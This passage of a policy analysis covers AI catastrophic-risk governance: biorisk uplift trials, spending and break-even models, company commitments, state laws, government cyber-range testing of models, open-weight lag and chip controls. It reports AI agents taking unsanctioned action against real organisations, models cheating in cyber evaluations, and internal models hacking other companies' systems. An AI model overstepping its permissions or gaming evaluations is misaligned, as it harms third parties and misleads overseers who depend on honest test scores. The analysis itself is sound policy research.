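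In one laboratory trial, forecasters overestimated how well beginners would do with help from AI. Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, gave 153 beginners eight weeks to try laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. Some participants could use only the internet, while others could also use AI models, including some models with their biological safeguards removed. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that 5.2 percent of the AI group completed all three core tasks, compared with 6.6 percent of the internet group, a difference too small to be meaningful. Before the results were known, 77 forecasters had given a median prediction of 27 percent for the AI group. The superforecasters among them expected 16 percent, which was closer to the result than the 40 percent the virologists expected.

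The same forecasters had put the annual risk of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 at 0.3 percent. After learning the result, the 65 who answered again gave a median of 0.2 percent, though only 26 lowered their own estimates, while 30 left theirs unchanged and nine raised them. They also said they would put the risk at 0.7 percent if a repeat of the trial found that AI made beginners five times as successful. In their view, a large gain in laboratory skill would roughly double the risk, since other obstacles would remain.

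The trial leaves open the possibility that AI helps beginners. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, the paper on the trial, estimates that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The uncertainty ranges from 0.74 times, which would mean that AI made success less likely, to 2.62 times. The trial also used models from the summer of 2025, and newer ones are far more capable.

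Tests done on a computer gave different results. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual Use In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), beginners with AI were about four times as accurate on biosecurity-related problems as beginners with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four task sets that had expert scores. The two results are compatible, because someone can know what to do and still fail to keep the cells alive. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) argues that analysts should study the whole chain of an attack, including access to materials, skills and equipment, and not only a model's knowledge.

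The 2026 study also found that almost 90 percent of its participants reported little difficulty getting information with dangerous uses, despite the models' restrictions. If the experts who forecast 0.4 percent assumed that restrictions would mostly work, the actual restrictions would remove less risk than they expected.

### Two estimates of how much to spend

A government that knows a package removes two and a half points of risk still has to decide how much to pay for it. Economists usually start from the *value of a statistical life*, which they infer from what people pay for small reductions in their risk of death, or the extra wages they demand for small increases. American agencies use about $10 million, which means that an average person would pay about $1,000 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying.

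*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) applies this figure to human extinction. Avoiding a 1 percent chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than the American economy produces per person in a year. Jones also compares AI with Covid-19, which killed about 0.3 percent of those at risk. The United States gave up nearly 4 percent of a year's output during the pandemic, mostly because people limited their own activity to avoid infection.

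What people would pay to be rid of a risk is only part of the answer, because money may not remove it. Jones supposes that AI poses a single risk of extinction at the end of a period of about ten years, and that spending *x* reduces that risk as follows:

δ(*x*) = δ₀ × [(1 − φ) + φ*e*^(−α*x*)]

Here δ₀ is the risk if nobody spends anything, φ is the share of it that money could ever remove, and α measures how quickly money removes that share. In the main case, δ₀ is 1 percent and φ is one half. Jones sets α so that spending a full year's GDP would eliminate half of the removable risk. Optimal spending is then 15.8 percent of GDP every year for the decade, which lowers the risk of extinction from 1 percent to 0.67 percent. At the current size of the American economy, that is more than $4 trillion a year. Jones leaves future generations out of this calculation. Giving them even modest weight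 raises optimal spending to 29.5 percent of GDP.

Because these inputs were guesses, Jones ran the model ten million times with different ones. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1 percent of GDP. It was at least 1 percent in about two-thirds of the runs and zero in a third. Gilson (2026), in an article for Stanford's business school, puts 1 percent of GDP at more than $310 billion a year.

Jones shows that spending is worthwhile only if the first dollar returns more than a dollar's worth of safety. In the main case, it returns about three dollars' worth. If spending were one-fifth as effective, or if the original risk were 0.1 percent, the first dollar would return less than it cost and the best budget would be zero. Nobody has measured how much extinction risk a dollar removes, and an error of a factor of five would not be surprising. Jones makes a strong case that effective measures would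 be worth enormous sums, but cannot establish from the model whether such measures exist on that scale.

In *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, Danial Lashkari of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York found it fairly clear what a country buys when it spends money on a pandemic, but less clear what it buys when it spends money to reduce AI risk. Most proposals for reducing the risk would also change the pace of AI development, so one cannot treat them as a separate budget item. Lashkari also noted that the way researchers frame questions can bias the surveys behind estimates of extinction risk.

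Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, accepts that society should invest much more but doubts that Jones's way of valuing lives describes what countries will actually do. Jones treats human extinction as the sum of individual deaths, which may not be how people see it. Chevalier tested this with asteroid defence, since asteroids could also kill everyone. American spending on it implies a value of about $0.75 million per life, a tenth of the figure Jones would use. Perhaps people care less about extinction than Jones assumes, or perhaps they cannot judge such small probabilities. Other countries also benefit from American spending, so each country has a reason to let others pay.

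Growiec and Prettner (2025) also give a large estimate in *The Economics of p(doom)*. They calculate that society should be willing to give up at least 10 percent of consumption every year, even on the very low estimate of the risk that they attribute to the AI researcher Yann LeCun. However, they assume that the payment guarantees a good outcome. Their figure is therefore the value of perfect safety, and a government should pay less for an imperfect measure.

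Shulman and Thornley ask the narrower question of whether a particular list of measures passes the cost-benefit test that American agencies apply to road safety and pollution. They count only catastrophes that kill at least five billion people. They use published estimates for AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war to arrive at a 17 percent risk over a century. If the risk is the same in every decade, that works out to about 1.85 percent for the next one.

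Shulman and Thornley's list of measures would cost less than $400 billion over ten years, and they judge that it would lower the risk of such a catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. Five billion deaths in a world of nine billion people would give each American at least a five-in-nine chance of dying, so the measures would save about 181,500 American lives on average. At $7 million per life, the lowest value the Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. They then assume that the government pays the full cost at the start and that the benefit comes only after ten years. At the highest discount rate that agencies use, 7 percent a year, the benefit shrinks to $646 billion. That still exceeds the cost, even though the calculation counts only American lives.

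These choices are deliberately cautious. With a reduction of 0.5 percentage points, which Shulman and Thornley consider more likely, and more usual values for life and discounting, the benefits are over 20 times the cost. The assumed reduction is the weak point. Shulman and Thornley defend the 0.1 figure by asking readers to imagine a thousand possible versions of the world and to agree that the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one. This claim is modest, but it is a judgment about the whole list of measures, with no estimate for each one.

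The list is also mostly about pandemics. Of the roughly $320 billion in itemised costs, about $300 billion goes to biological defences and at most $10 billion to AI safety and governance, so someone could accept the result for the whole list and still think the AI part worthless. However, by the same cautious method, $10 billion spent on the AI part would pay for itself if it lowered the ten-year risk by only about 0.0015 percentage points, or one chance in 65,000.

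### A break-even case

The last calculation turns the usual question round. Instead of estimating a probability and then working out whether a measure is worthwhile, one can work out how high the probability would have to be. Let *C* be the cost of the measure, *L* the loss from a catastrophe and *f* the fraction of such catastrophes that the measure would avert. The measure pays for itself if the probability of a catastrophe during the period is at least:

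*p* = *C* / (*f* × *L*)

IFP proposed a budget of at least $84 million a year for CAISI, or $252 million over three years. If an agency with that budget would avert one in ten catastrophes, each of which would do $200 billion of damage, it would prevent an average of $20 billion of damage for each catastrophe that would otherwise occur. It would break even if the probability of a catastrophe over the three years were 1.26 percent ($252 million divided by $20 billion), or about 0.42 percent a year.

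People who disagree widely about the danger can often agree on a decision like this. On these figures, someone who puts the three-year risk at 2 percent and someone who puts it at 20 percent should both fund the agency. Only people who put it below 1.26 percent have a reason to object.

The figures themselves are open to dispute, and the table changes one at a time.

| Change to the original case | Break-even probability over three years |
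|---|---|
| None | 1.26% |
| The agency costs twice as much | 2.52% |
| Companies spend another $1 billion on complying | 6.26% |
| The agency averts one catastrophe in four | 0.50% |
| The agency averts one catastrophe in 100 | 12.6% |
| The catastrophe costs $20 billion | 12.6% |
| The catastrophe costs $1 trillion | 0.25% |
| The catastrophe costs $16 trillion | 0.016% |

The last row uses an estimate, cited by Shulman and Thornley, of what Covid-19 cost the United States. Almost any serious probability of a disaster that size justifies the agency. The original case involves a much smaller disaster of $200 billion. At $10 million per life, that is equivalent to 20,000 deaths, which is well short of mass death on a national scale.

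Errors in the inputs multiply together. If the agency cost twice as much as assumed and averted half as many catastrophes, each half as large, the break-even probability would rise eightfold, to about 10 percent. Many people who would have approved the agency under the original assumptions would then reject it.

The least certain input is the assumption that the agency averts one in ten catastrophes. Testing AI models averts a catastrophe only if the agency finds the danger, someone acts on the finding, and the action works. If the chances of these are 50, 40 and 50 percent, the agency averts 10 percent of catastrophes. CAISI cannot forbid a model, so the 40 percent depends on whether companies or other officials act on its findings. If they act only one time in ten, the agency averts 2.5 percent of catastrophes and the break-even probability rises to about 5 percent. A law that gave someone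 the power to act might therefore increase the agency's value more than a larger budget would.

One can also calculate what fraction of the added risk the agency must remove to justify its cost. In the experts' influenza scenario, AI raised the three-year risk of a major epidemic by 2.8 percentage points over the baseline. If such an epidemic killed 100,000 Americans, the loss would be $1 trillion at $10 million per life. The agency would then pay for itself if it averted about one in 110 of the additional epidemics. That is a small fraction, but an agency whose warnings everyone ignored would not avert any.

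### Displaced risk and false precision

A measure may move a danger somewhere else. If American DNA companies screen their orders, an attacker can try a company in a country that does not. If closed models refuse to help, the attacker can download an open one. An estimate should therefore subtract the share of the risk that reappears. If 60 percent of the catastrophes that the agency blocks happened anyway by another route, its success rate would fall from 10 percent to 4 percent, and the break-even probability would rise from 1.26 percent to 3.15 percent.

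The risk a measure shifts elsewhere can even exceed the risk it removes. Chevalier warns that if the United States restrained its own AI development, countries with more to gain from immediate growth might respond by taking greater risks. AI safety research has a milder problem, since other countries may use the results without contributing. This is a reason to prefer measures that also benefit other countries over those that burden only the country adopting them. The reason applies more strongly to a limit on training than to an agency that tests models. Todd goes further and says any of the usual proposals could easily make things worse.

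False precision is harder to correct because the arithmetic looks the same whether or not the inputs are precise. The forecasters' median before the laboratory trial was 0.3 percent, but a quarter of them put the annual risk at 0.005 percent or less and another quarter put it at 1 percent or more, a two-hundredfold difference. Over three years, that range runs from about 0.015 percent to 3 percent. For the agency in the original case, the upper figure would justify twice the expense, while the lower would justify only a small fraction of it.

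A median can also be the wrong number to use. Suppose an official finds 0.005, 0.3 and 1 percent equally believable. A cost-benefit calculation needs the average of the three, which is 0.435 percent, nearly one and a half times the median. The high estimates matter more because they account for most of the expected damage. Lashkari points out that some decision-makers would go further and plan for the worst probability they cannot rule out.

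Agreement among forecasters also gives little reason to trust their estimates. Their estimates of the outbreak risk moved much closer together after they saw the trial's result and one another's predictions, probably partly through learning and partly through imitation. Participants in the two biological surveys also erred in opposite directions. Most in the first expected AI to reach its performance on a written test years later than it did, while most in the second expected too much from AI in a real laboratory.

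In biology, researchers can study a chain of steps one by one, but loss of control has no equivalent of the laboratory trial. Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026) judge in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* that people do not yet understand well enough what could trigger catastrophic risks, including AI systems that deceive people or copy themselves. Estimates of both the probability of loss of control and the fraction of that risk a measure would avert therefore rest on judgment. An official can still calculate the break-even figure and ask the measure's opponents why they are confident that the true probability is lower.

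## Getting information: reporting, testing and company commitments

AI companies hold most of the evidence about what their models can do, so a government that follows the two-stage strategy usually begins by trying to obtain it. Gathering this evidence costs little compared with other measures, and officials can start quickly because they can request it before Congress gives them the power to demand it. A government also has to know which models are the most dangerous before it can restrict or halt them.

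But information lowers the risk only when someone acts on it. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) relays a New York Times report that OpenAI executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If the report is right, the company had the information and still did not prevent the harm. As in the earlier break-even calculation, even a reporting rule that every company obeys is worth very little if nobody acts on the reports.

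### Promises without penalties

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made eight commitments to the Biden White House, with no penalty for breaking them. Among other things, they promised to let insiders and outsiders test their models before release, to protect unreleased weights from theft, and to report publicly on what their models could and could not do. Nine more companies joined on the same terms over the following year.

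*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored all sixteen companies on what they had disclosed. The average score was 53 percent, and OpenAI had the highest, at 83 percent. On protecting model weights, the average was only 17 percent, and eleven companies scored zero. A zero does not prove poor security, because a company that protects its weights well but does not disclose it gets no credit, and security teams have good reasons not to disclose. But outsiders cannot tell such a company from one with poor security, so the promise to protect weights gives the government little to rely on.

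A company can also change its promises. The original 2023 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own rules for handling dangerous capabilities, committed it to stop training more powerful models if its safety measures had not kept up. In February 2026 the company dropped that commitment, as TIME reported in *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*. The new version separates the steps Anthropic will take on its own from those it thinks the whole industry should take, and it adds regular public reports on the risks of the company's models. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that stopping while competitors carried on would not help anyone.

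Kaplan's reason applies to any safety promise a company makes alone. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) notes that Anthropic had also said it could lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a capability threshold without those safeguards. A clause like that can let the least careful developer set the standard for the rest. Mengesha also cites experiments in which players had to pool money to avoid a shared disaster. When the players did not know exactly where the disaster threshold lay, contributions collapsed, even among those who understood the stakes and preferred to cooperate. AI companies that disagree about which capabilities are too dangerous are in a similar position.

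The White House accord of 29 September 2026 avoids part of this problem because six competitors signed the same text. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of checks. Each company sets up controls to monitor its models during training and use, including for cyber, biological and chemical dangers. An internal team checks that the controls work, and an outside auditor checks again. An independent committee of the board then receives the reports and makes sure that problems are fixed. Microsoft and Amazon made the 2023 commitments but did not sign the accord.

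The accord had no dates, but the companies agreed on some later. By 31 December, they are to hire the auditor, form the internal team and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January, but the companies only "aim" to hold a board committee meeting by then, and Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. In January, outsiders will therefore be able to check whether each company has hired an auditor, but they may not be able to check whether the auditor has found anything.

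No company faces a fine for missing these dates. President Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said AI firms should police themselves. According to Mascellino, the text states that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it but told reporters it was only "a start". The accord's main value for now may be as a model for a later Congress, since six leading developers have already agreed that outside audits are reasonable.

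### Early access for the government

Under the accord, companies choose who examines them. An executive order of June 2026 added the government as an examiner. Under its voluntary framework, certain developers give the government access to their models up to 30 days before public release. *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, an analysis by the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, describes the purpose as assessing risks to national security and cybersecurity. The order disclaims any licensing requirement.

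Lawfare, a publication on national security law, argued in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) that the arrangement amounts to licensing in practice. In June 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models, and OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. After those cases, a developer may not feel free to refuse access. This pressure probably gets officials more information than a purely voluntary scheme would, but they apply it without the published standards and appeals that a licensing law would normally provide.

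The public learns little from the framework. The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) that the administration was still withholding details of it in early November. Officials have good reason to keep dangerous test results secret, but if they also keep the procedure secret, outsiders can't judge whether a finding has ever affected a model's release.

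### What three states require

State law is the first of these tools to carry fines. California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Illinois legislature passed a bill, SB 315, in 2026, but the governor had not yet signed it when FPF compared the three in the middle of the year.

All three laws apply to developers of models whose training takes more than 10^26 operations. The heaviest duties fall on large developers, which California defines as those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The laws count harms short of mass death as catastrophic. California's threshold is a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage.

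A large developer must publish a safety framework. In it, the company explains at what point it would consider a model's risk catastrophic, what it would do then, how it protects its weights, and how it decides whether to use a model internally or release it. The company must review the framework every year and publish any important change within 30 days. A developer also publishes a report with each new frontier model, covering the model's intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must include their risk assessments in this report and describe outsiders' role in them.

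| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since 1 January 2026 | In force from 1 January 2027 | Awaiting signature in mid-2026 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Highest penalty per violation | $1 million | $3 million for repeat violations | $3 million for repeat violations |
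| Independent audit | No | No | Yes, for large developers |
| Regular filings on ownership | No | Yes, for large developers | Yes, for large developers |

California and Illinois also protect employees who report dangers. Developers in those states must tell covered employees about their rights and give them a way to raise concerns anonymously inside the company.

The fines are small for companies of this size. Basu reports that in September OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion in new funding, which is 30,000 times California's maximum fine. FPF notes that the state laws do not clearly cap total fines for a continuing violation, so they could add up. Even so, bad publicity and investors' questions probably worry a large developer more than the fines do.

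SB 53 strengthens voluntary promises more than the size of its fines suggests. A large developer that breaks its own published framework breaks the law, so the attorney general can enforce promises the company wrote itself. But the law does not specify what a company must promise, and the company can change its promises. If Anthropic wanted to remove another commitment from its framework, it would have to publish and explain the change, and the attorney general could then enforce only the weaker version.

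### What a government test can find

These laws mostly collect what companies know and choose to write down. A government tester can discover something the company does not know, or confirm a claim that the public would otherwise have to take on trust. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a research body in the British government's science department, published an example on 1 December 2026.

AISI tests models on *cyber ranges*, simulated computer networks that a model has to break into without human help. In April it reported on an easier range, a small, weakly defended company network with 32 steps to complete. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to solve it, in three of ten attempts, and completed 22 steps on average. But AISI had planted a weak route in that network for models to find, so the result did not show whether a model could get into a network that someone had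 tried to secure properly.

AISI built a harder range, Zero Energy, to find out. According to its *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the range has no intentional way in, and specialists reviewed its security design. It imitates the office network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI worked with the security firm SpecterOps and took five months to design, build and secure the range.

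| OpenAI model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

Twelve successes in a row are strong evidence, because a model with a true success rate of 78 percent would have only about a 5 percent chance of achieving them. The newer Astra also needed little more than a third of the time and money its predecessor did. The failure of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from July, is weaker evidence, because AISI thinks the model might have succeeded with more time or different instructions. In separate work, AISI found that how capable a model appears depends on how much computing power testers allow it.

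OpenAI had already rated GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical", its top category of cyber danger, and AISI judged that its own results supported the rating. A model is rated Critical if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target from start to finish, given only a general goal, or if it can find serious unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems. An outside test would matter more if a company had called a dangerous model safe.

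AISI ran the test with the models' cyber safeguards switched off, and its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) cautions that the results do not reflect performance in public use. The results are closer to what someone could do after stealing the weights or bypassing the safeguards. An official who wants to know how much risk the public release adds also needs a test of the safeguards.

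Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes the other limits more fully. The network had automatic defences but no security team watching it, so the test cannot show whether the models would escape detection. It was smaller than most company networks and had no cloud systems or real users. A setup error also gave the models more internal access at the start than AISI intended, so they began roughly where an attacker would be after gaining a first foothold. In the next version, AISI plans to test starting points inside and outside the network separately. It has not yet run other companies' models on the range, so the result cannot show whether OpenAI is ahead.

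AISI calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling" because the models may be capable of more than this one network required. The test probably does understate the models' skills, but it may overstate how easily they would succeed against a company whose staff were watching for attacks.

Testing can itself be risky. In another 2026 cyber evaluation, AISI discovered that AI agents had taken "sustained, unsanctioned action" against real people and organisations. It disclosed the incident and has since changed its security. AISI has also found models cheating in all its cyber evaluations, so its staff must read through what a model did before they trust the score. A government that wants to test dangerous models therefore needs secure premises and experienced staff as well as access to the models.

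### From a finding to a response

AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, and OpenAI released it on 17 November. Thesis9 reports that OpenAI launched it with tighter safeguards on riskier cyber help and extra vetting for anyone who wanted broader access. It is unclear whether AISI's findings led to those precautions. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) responded publicly with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). According to Constantin, the NCSC told organisations to reassess their resilience. By then the model had been on sale for two weeks, though the public version had its safeguards on.

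The 30 days under the American order are plenty of time to run an existing test, since AISI needed four days. That is too little time to build a new test like Zero Energy or to run a biology experiment like the eight-week trial of beginners in the laboratory. To use the 30 days well, officials have to prepare their tests long before they know which model is coming. In biology, they may have to rely on faster tests that provide less evidence about real laboratories.

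They also have to plan how they will respond to a bad result. Mengesha argues that AI policy has concentrated on prevention and neglected this planning. Leading developers have set internal thresholds for tightening safeguards, but they have not told one another, or the operators of power grids and hospitals, how they would respond to a crisis involving more than one company. Other fields arrange this in advance. International health rules require countries to report an outbreak within a fixed time, and nuclear authorities share a scale for classifying accidents so they don't have to argue about definitions during an emergency.

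Mengesha proposes a registry of plans for AI crises. A public authority would write scenarios, and developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and agencies would file plans that set out what would make them act and what they would do. The authority would check the plans for gaps and conflicts. A company might post a bond and lose it if it failed to follow its plan. Companies have reasons to resist, because vague plans leave them room to bargain with regulators and competitors. A badly chosen threshold for acting would also do harm, since repeated false alarms would lead people to ignore warnings. But even without bonds, a registry would let officials find gaps before a crisis, such as every company expecting someone else to warn hospitals.

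### An incident that the laws missed

IFP found that neither California's law nor New York's would have required OpenAI to disclose a serious 2026 incident in which one of its internal models hacked into other companies' systems. Both laws do, however, require companies to cover internal models in their safety frameworks.

A likely reason is the definition of a critical safety incident. According to FPF, the state laws generally require either actual harm, such as death, injury or loss of property, or a model deceiving its developer to escape control or monitoring. An intrusion that injures nobody and involves no clear deception could fall outside this definition. Legislators had a reason to be strict, since reports of minor faults could overwhelm a small state office. However, investigators can learn as much from a near miss as from an accident, and they can do so while there is still time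 to prevent the accident.

The public knows about several such cases anyway because the companies disclosed them. Mascellino reports that Anthropic has described four in which its Claude models got into other organisations' systems without permission, and that Meta and OpenAI have disclosed incidents of their own. These disclosures support the case for voluntary reporting. But nobody can count the incidents that companies have kept to themselves, and companies have the most reason to hide the most embarrassing ones.

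The reporting gap extends beyond accidents. IFP notes that companies have almost no legal duty to disclose how capable their internal models are, how far ahead of public models they are, or how much of the company's research they now do. Officials who wanted to slow automated AI research would need this information. Bills in Congress would extend reporting requirements to internal models.

### Who should learn what, and when

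IFP generally prefers public reports but would reserve some especially sensitive information for the government. Publication lets independent experts correct mistakes, helps other companies protect themselves, and puts pressure on officials who would rather ignore a warning. But a confidential report can include details that would help an attacker, and a company may be franker if its report won't be published. Reporting can combine both approaches. AISI, for example, published its models' success rates and the limits of its test without giving attackers instructions. An incident law could require a prompt confidential report with full details, then a shorter public one after the company has fixed the problem. The public report would let people see whether anyone acted on the confidential one.

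IFP wants companies to publish figures on their models' capabilities and research methods voluntarily, as OpenAI did with GPT-3 in 2020, and would limit legal duties to matters such as risk management and incidents. It thinks leading companies in the United States and China already know most of the general technical facts, so publishing them would reveal little. That may be true of the industry's overall progress, but a company with an unusual lead has more to lose by publishing. Officials most need figures from companies with such a lead, and a purely voluntary system would probably fail to get them. Requiring companies to report a few capability measures to CAISI confidentially would be a reasonable compromise.

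The choice of tester involves a similar trade-off. A developer's own staff know the model best and can examine it throughout training, but their employer profits from an early release. Government testers do not profit from the release and may know about threats that the company does not, but they depend on the company for access and on politicians for money and staff. The accord and the Illinois law both rely on private auditors, who could add capacity, but a company that hires its own auditor can look for a lenient one. The most sensible arrangement is for the company to do the routine testing and for outsiders to repeat the tests on which a release depends. AISI could run Zero Energy without safeguards only because it had a version of the model that ordinary users cannot get, so a right to outside testing needs to include that kind of access.

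Officials must also decide whether to examine models before release or before a company starts using them internally. Release is easier to regulate because it has a clear date and happens only a few times a year. A company may use many unfinished versions internally, and fully examining each one would delay its research, including its safety work. But a model can be stolen before release, or escape control inside the company. A short test before a model gets access to the internet or starts work on its successor would cover the most dangerous internal uses without stopping every experiment. The June order does not cover these uses because its 30-day period is counted back from public release, so the government may never learn of a model that a company keeps for its own staff.

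## Slowing the spread of dangerous capabilities and strengthening defences

When a new model can break into well-defended networks, at first only its developer and a few chosen users may have access to it. Some months later, anyone can download a model that does the same. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher at Georgetown University and former OpenAI board member, calls the time in between an *adaptation buffer*. A government needs to try to lengthen this buffer and also use it to prepare defences, because a longer buffer only postpones the attacks if nobody prepares, and even well-run preparations finish too late if the buffer is very short.

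Toner expects every buffer to end because matching an ability that some model already has costs less each year, even though training the best model costs more. A government can track who is building the most advanced systems by watching a few enormous data centres, but to keep a fixed ability from terrorists, such as the ability to help a novice engineer smallpox, it has to watch more people every year. Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear weapon needed less and less uranium. Inspectors would start with enrichment plants and end up watching anyone with a large plot of land, since ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

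The government can gain time either by delaying the date when a dangerous capability becomes widely available or by forecasting the capability earlier and starting to prepare before any model has it.

### Gladstone's 18 months

In Gladstone's action plan, Harris and colleagues used a related measure called the *breakout timeline*, the time an outsider would need to train a model from scratch that equals the best existing one. The plan's target was 18 months for an equivalent of GPT-4, even under worst-case assumptions.

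The breakout time depends mainly on how many chips the outsider can gather:

time = operations needed / (number of chips × useful operations per chip per second)

Suppose a model takes 2 × 10^25 operations to train, roughly what outside analysts usually estimate for GPT-4, and each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. With 1,000 chips, training takes 5 × 10^7 seconds, or about 19 months. With 10,000 chips, it takes less than two months. If researchers find a method that needs half as many operations, training on 1,000 chips takes only nine and a half months. To keep training time at 18 months or more, a regulator would have to limit any outside developer to about 1,000 chips and lower that limit whenever training methods improved.

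The breakout timeline also leaves out faster ways to gain dangerous capabilities. An outsider might steal a model's weights, train another model to imitate its answers, or download an open model. A government could meet the 18-month target and still have no buffer if a thief published the weights.

### How long the buffer is now

Analysts usually estimate the buffer by taking an open-weight model and finding the first closed model that performed as well. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) did this with an index of general ability, and AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* used hacking tasks. Epoch AI has an index of general ability and another for cybersecurity, which Barry used in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

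| Source and date | Ability | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | Average of the leading models | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | Amazon Ergo | 6 months |

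Except for Amazon's Ergo, all the models named in the table are Chinese. AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months in hacking for open models released between January and September 2025, so by its tests the buffer shrank. Barry's later figure is at the upper end of AISI's newer range, but the tests differ, so this does not show that the buffer has grown again. It is also unclear whether hacking ability spreads more slowly than general ability. CAISI found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, was similar in general ability to a closed model from December 2025 and in hacking ability to one from February 2026.

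The measured lag also depends on the method. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its developer released the weights on 4 November. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, because 29 days had passed without a better open model. Raschka also counts only closed models that the public can use. Companies may have had equally good private models earlier, and defenders with access to them would have had more time. Open models may also look better on public tests than they are. *How far behind are open models?*, a LessWrong post, puts the lag at 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks but 8 to 10 on private ones, which developers cannot tune their models for.

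Six months is therefore a reasonable planning figure for hacking, though a careful planner would also consider three. Gladstone wanted 18 months, three times the longer figure.

When open-weight models catch up and the buffer ends, most of the safeguards are lost too. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks that the nonprofit SaferAI set it. Cost is no obstacle either. AISI put the price of one long simulated attack at about $85 with the closed models it used for comparison, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

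### Chip controls and their enforcement

The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China. It also works with allies to restrict sales of the machines that make them, since otherwise China could eventually produce the chips itself. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Toner disputed chip companies' common claim that if American firms do not sell to a country, Chinese ones will, calling it "totally disconnected from the reality" of what China could make.

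China's shortage of computing power appears to be large. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that Huawei's site at Horinger, one of China's biggest AI data centres, had about 7 percent of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Yet Chinese companies release the best open-weight models, which are about three months behind the leading American models. Without export controls the gap might be even smaller, but it is still far short of 18 months.

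A simple model helps to explain why. Suppose that the cost of reaching a fixed ability falls by a factor of *r* each year, and that export controls multiply an outsider's costs by *m*. An outsider with a fixed budget then has to wait for the cost to fall by a further factor of *m*, which takes this many years:

delay = ln *m* / ln *r*

If the cost of reaching a given capability falls tenfold each year, controls that triple an outsider's costs delay them by just under six months. If it falls only threefold each year, the same controls delay them by a full year. Fast technical progress therefore makes chip controls less useful for delaying access to a given capability. They are more useful for limiting how many countries can build the very largest systems, which is the purpose Toner supports. Toner calls them useless for stopping someone with eight chips in a basement.

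The value of *m* depends on enforcement, which Congress was examining in December 2026. *'Troubling and potentially telling'* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, admitted after 11 hours of questioning that some of the company's chips had ended up in China, but said Nvidia did not know. Members of both parties want to see what the government had told Nvidia about Megaspeed, a Singapore-based buyer of its chips, and a Republican senator has demanded the Commerce Department's letters.

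This admission is weaker evidence of smuggling than it sounds. On the day Huang testified, EconoTimes' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang to Face Congress Over Megaspeed Probe* (2026) noted that public records did not establish that anyone had illegally diverted chips to China. Prosecutors are pursuing criminal cases about possible smuggling, but EconoTimes' *Lutnick Agrees to Testify Before Senate Banking Committee* (2026) says they are treating Nvidia as a witness. The number of chips matters more than the admission, because a few hundred would make little difference to a Chinese developer, while tens of thousands could supply a competitive training run.

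According to The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang's Nvidia comeback tour takes him to a hostile Congress* (2026), the hearings could lead to new export controls, and lawmakers have bills on tracking chips and on Blackwell, one of Nvidia's advanced lines. Tracking would make it harder for Huang to defend Nvidia by saying it did not know where its chips were.

### Theft, imitation and open release

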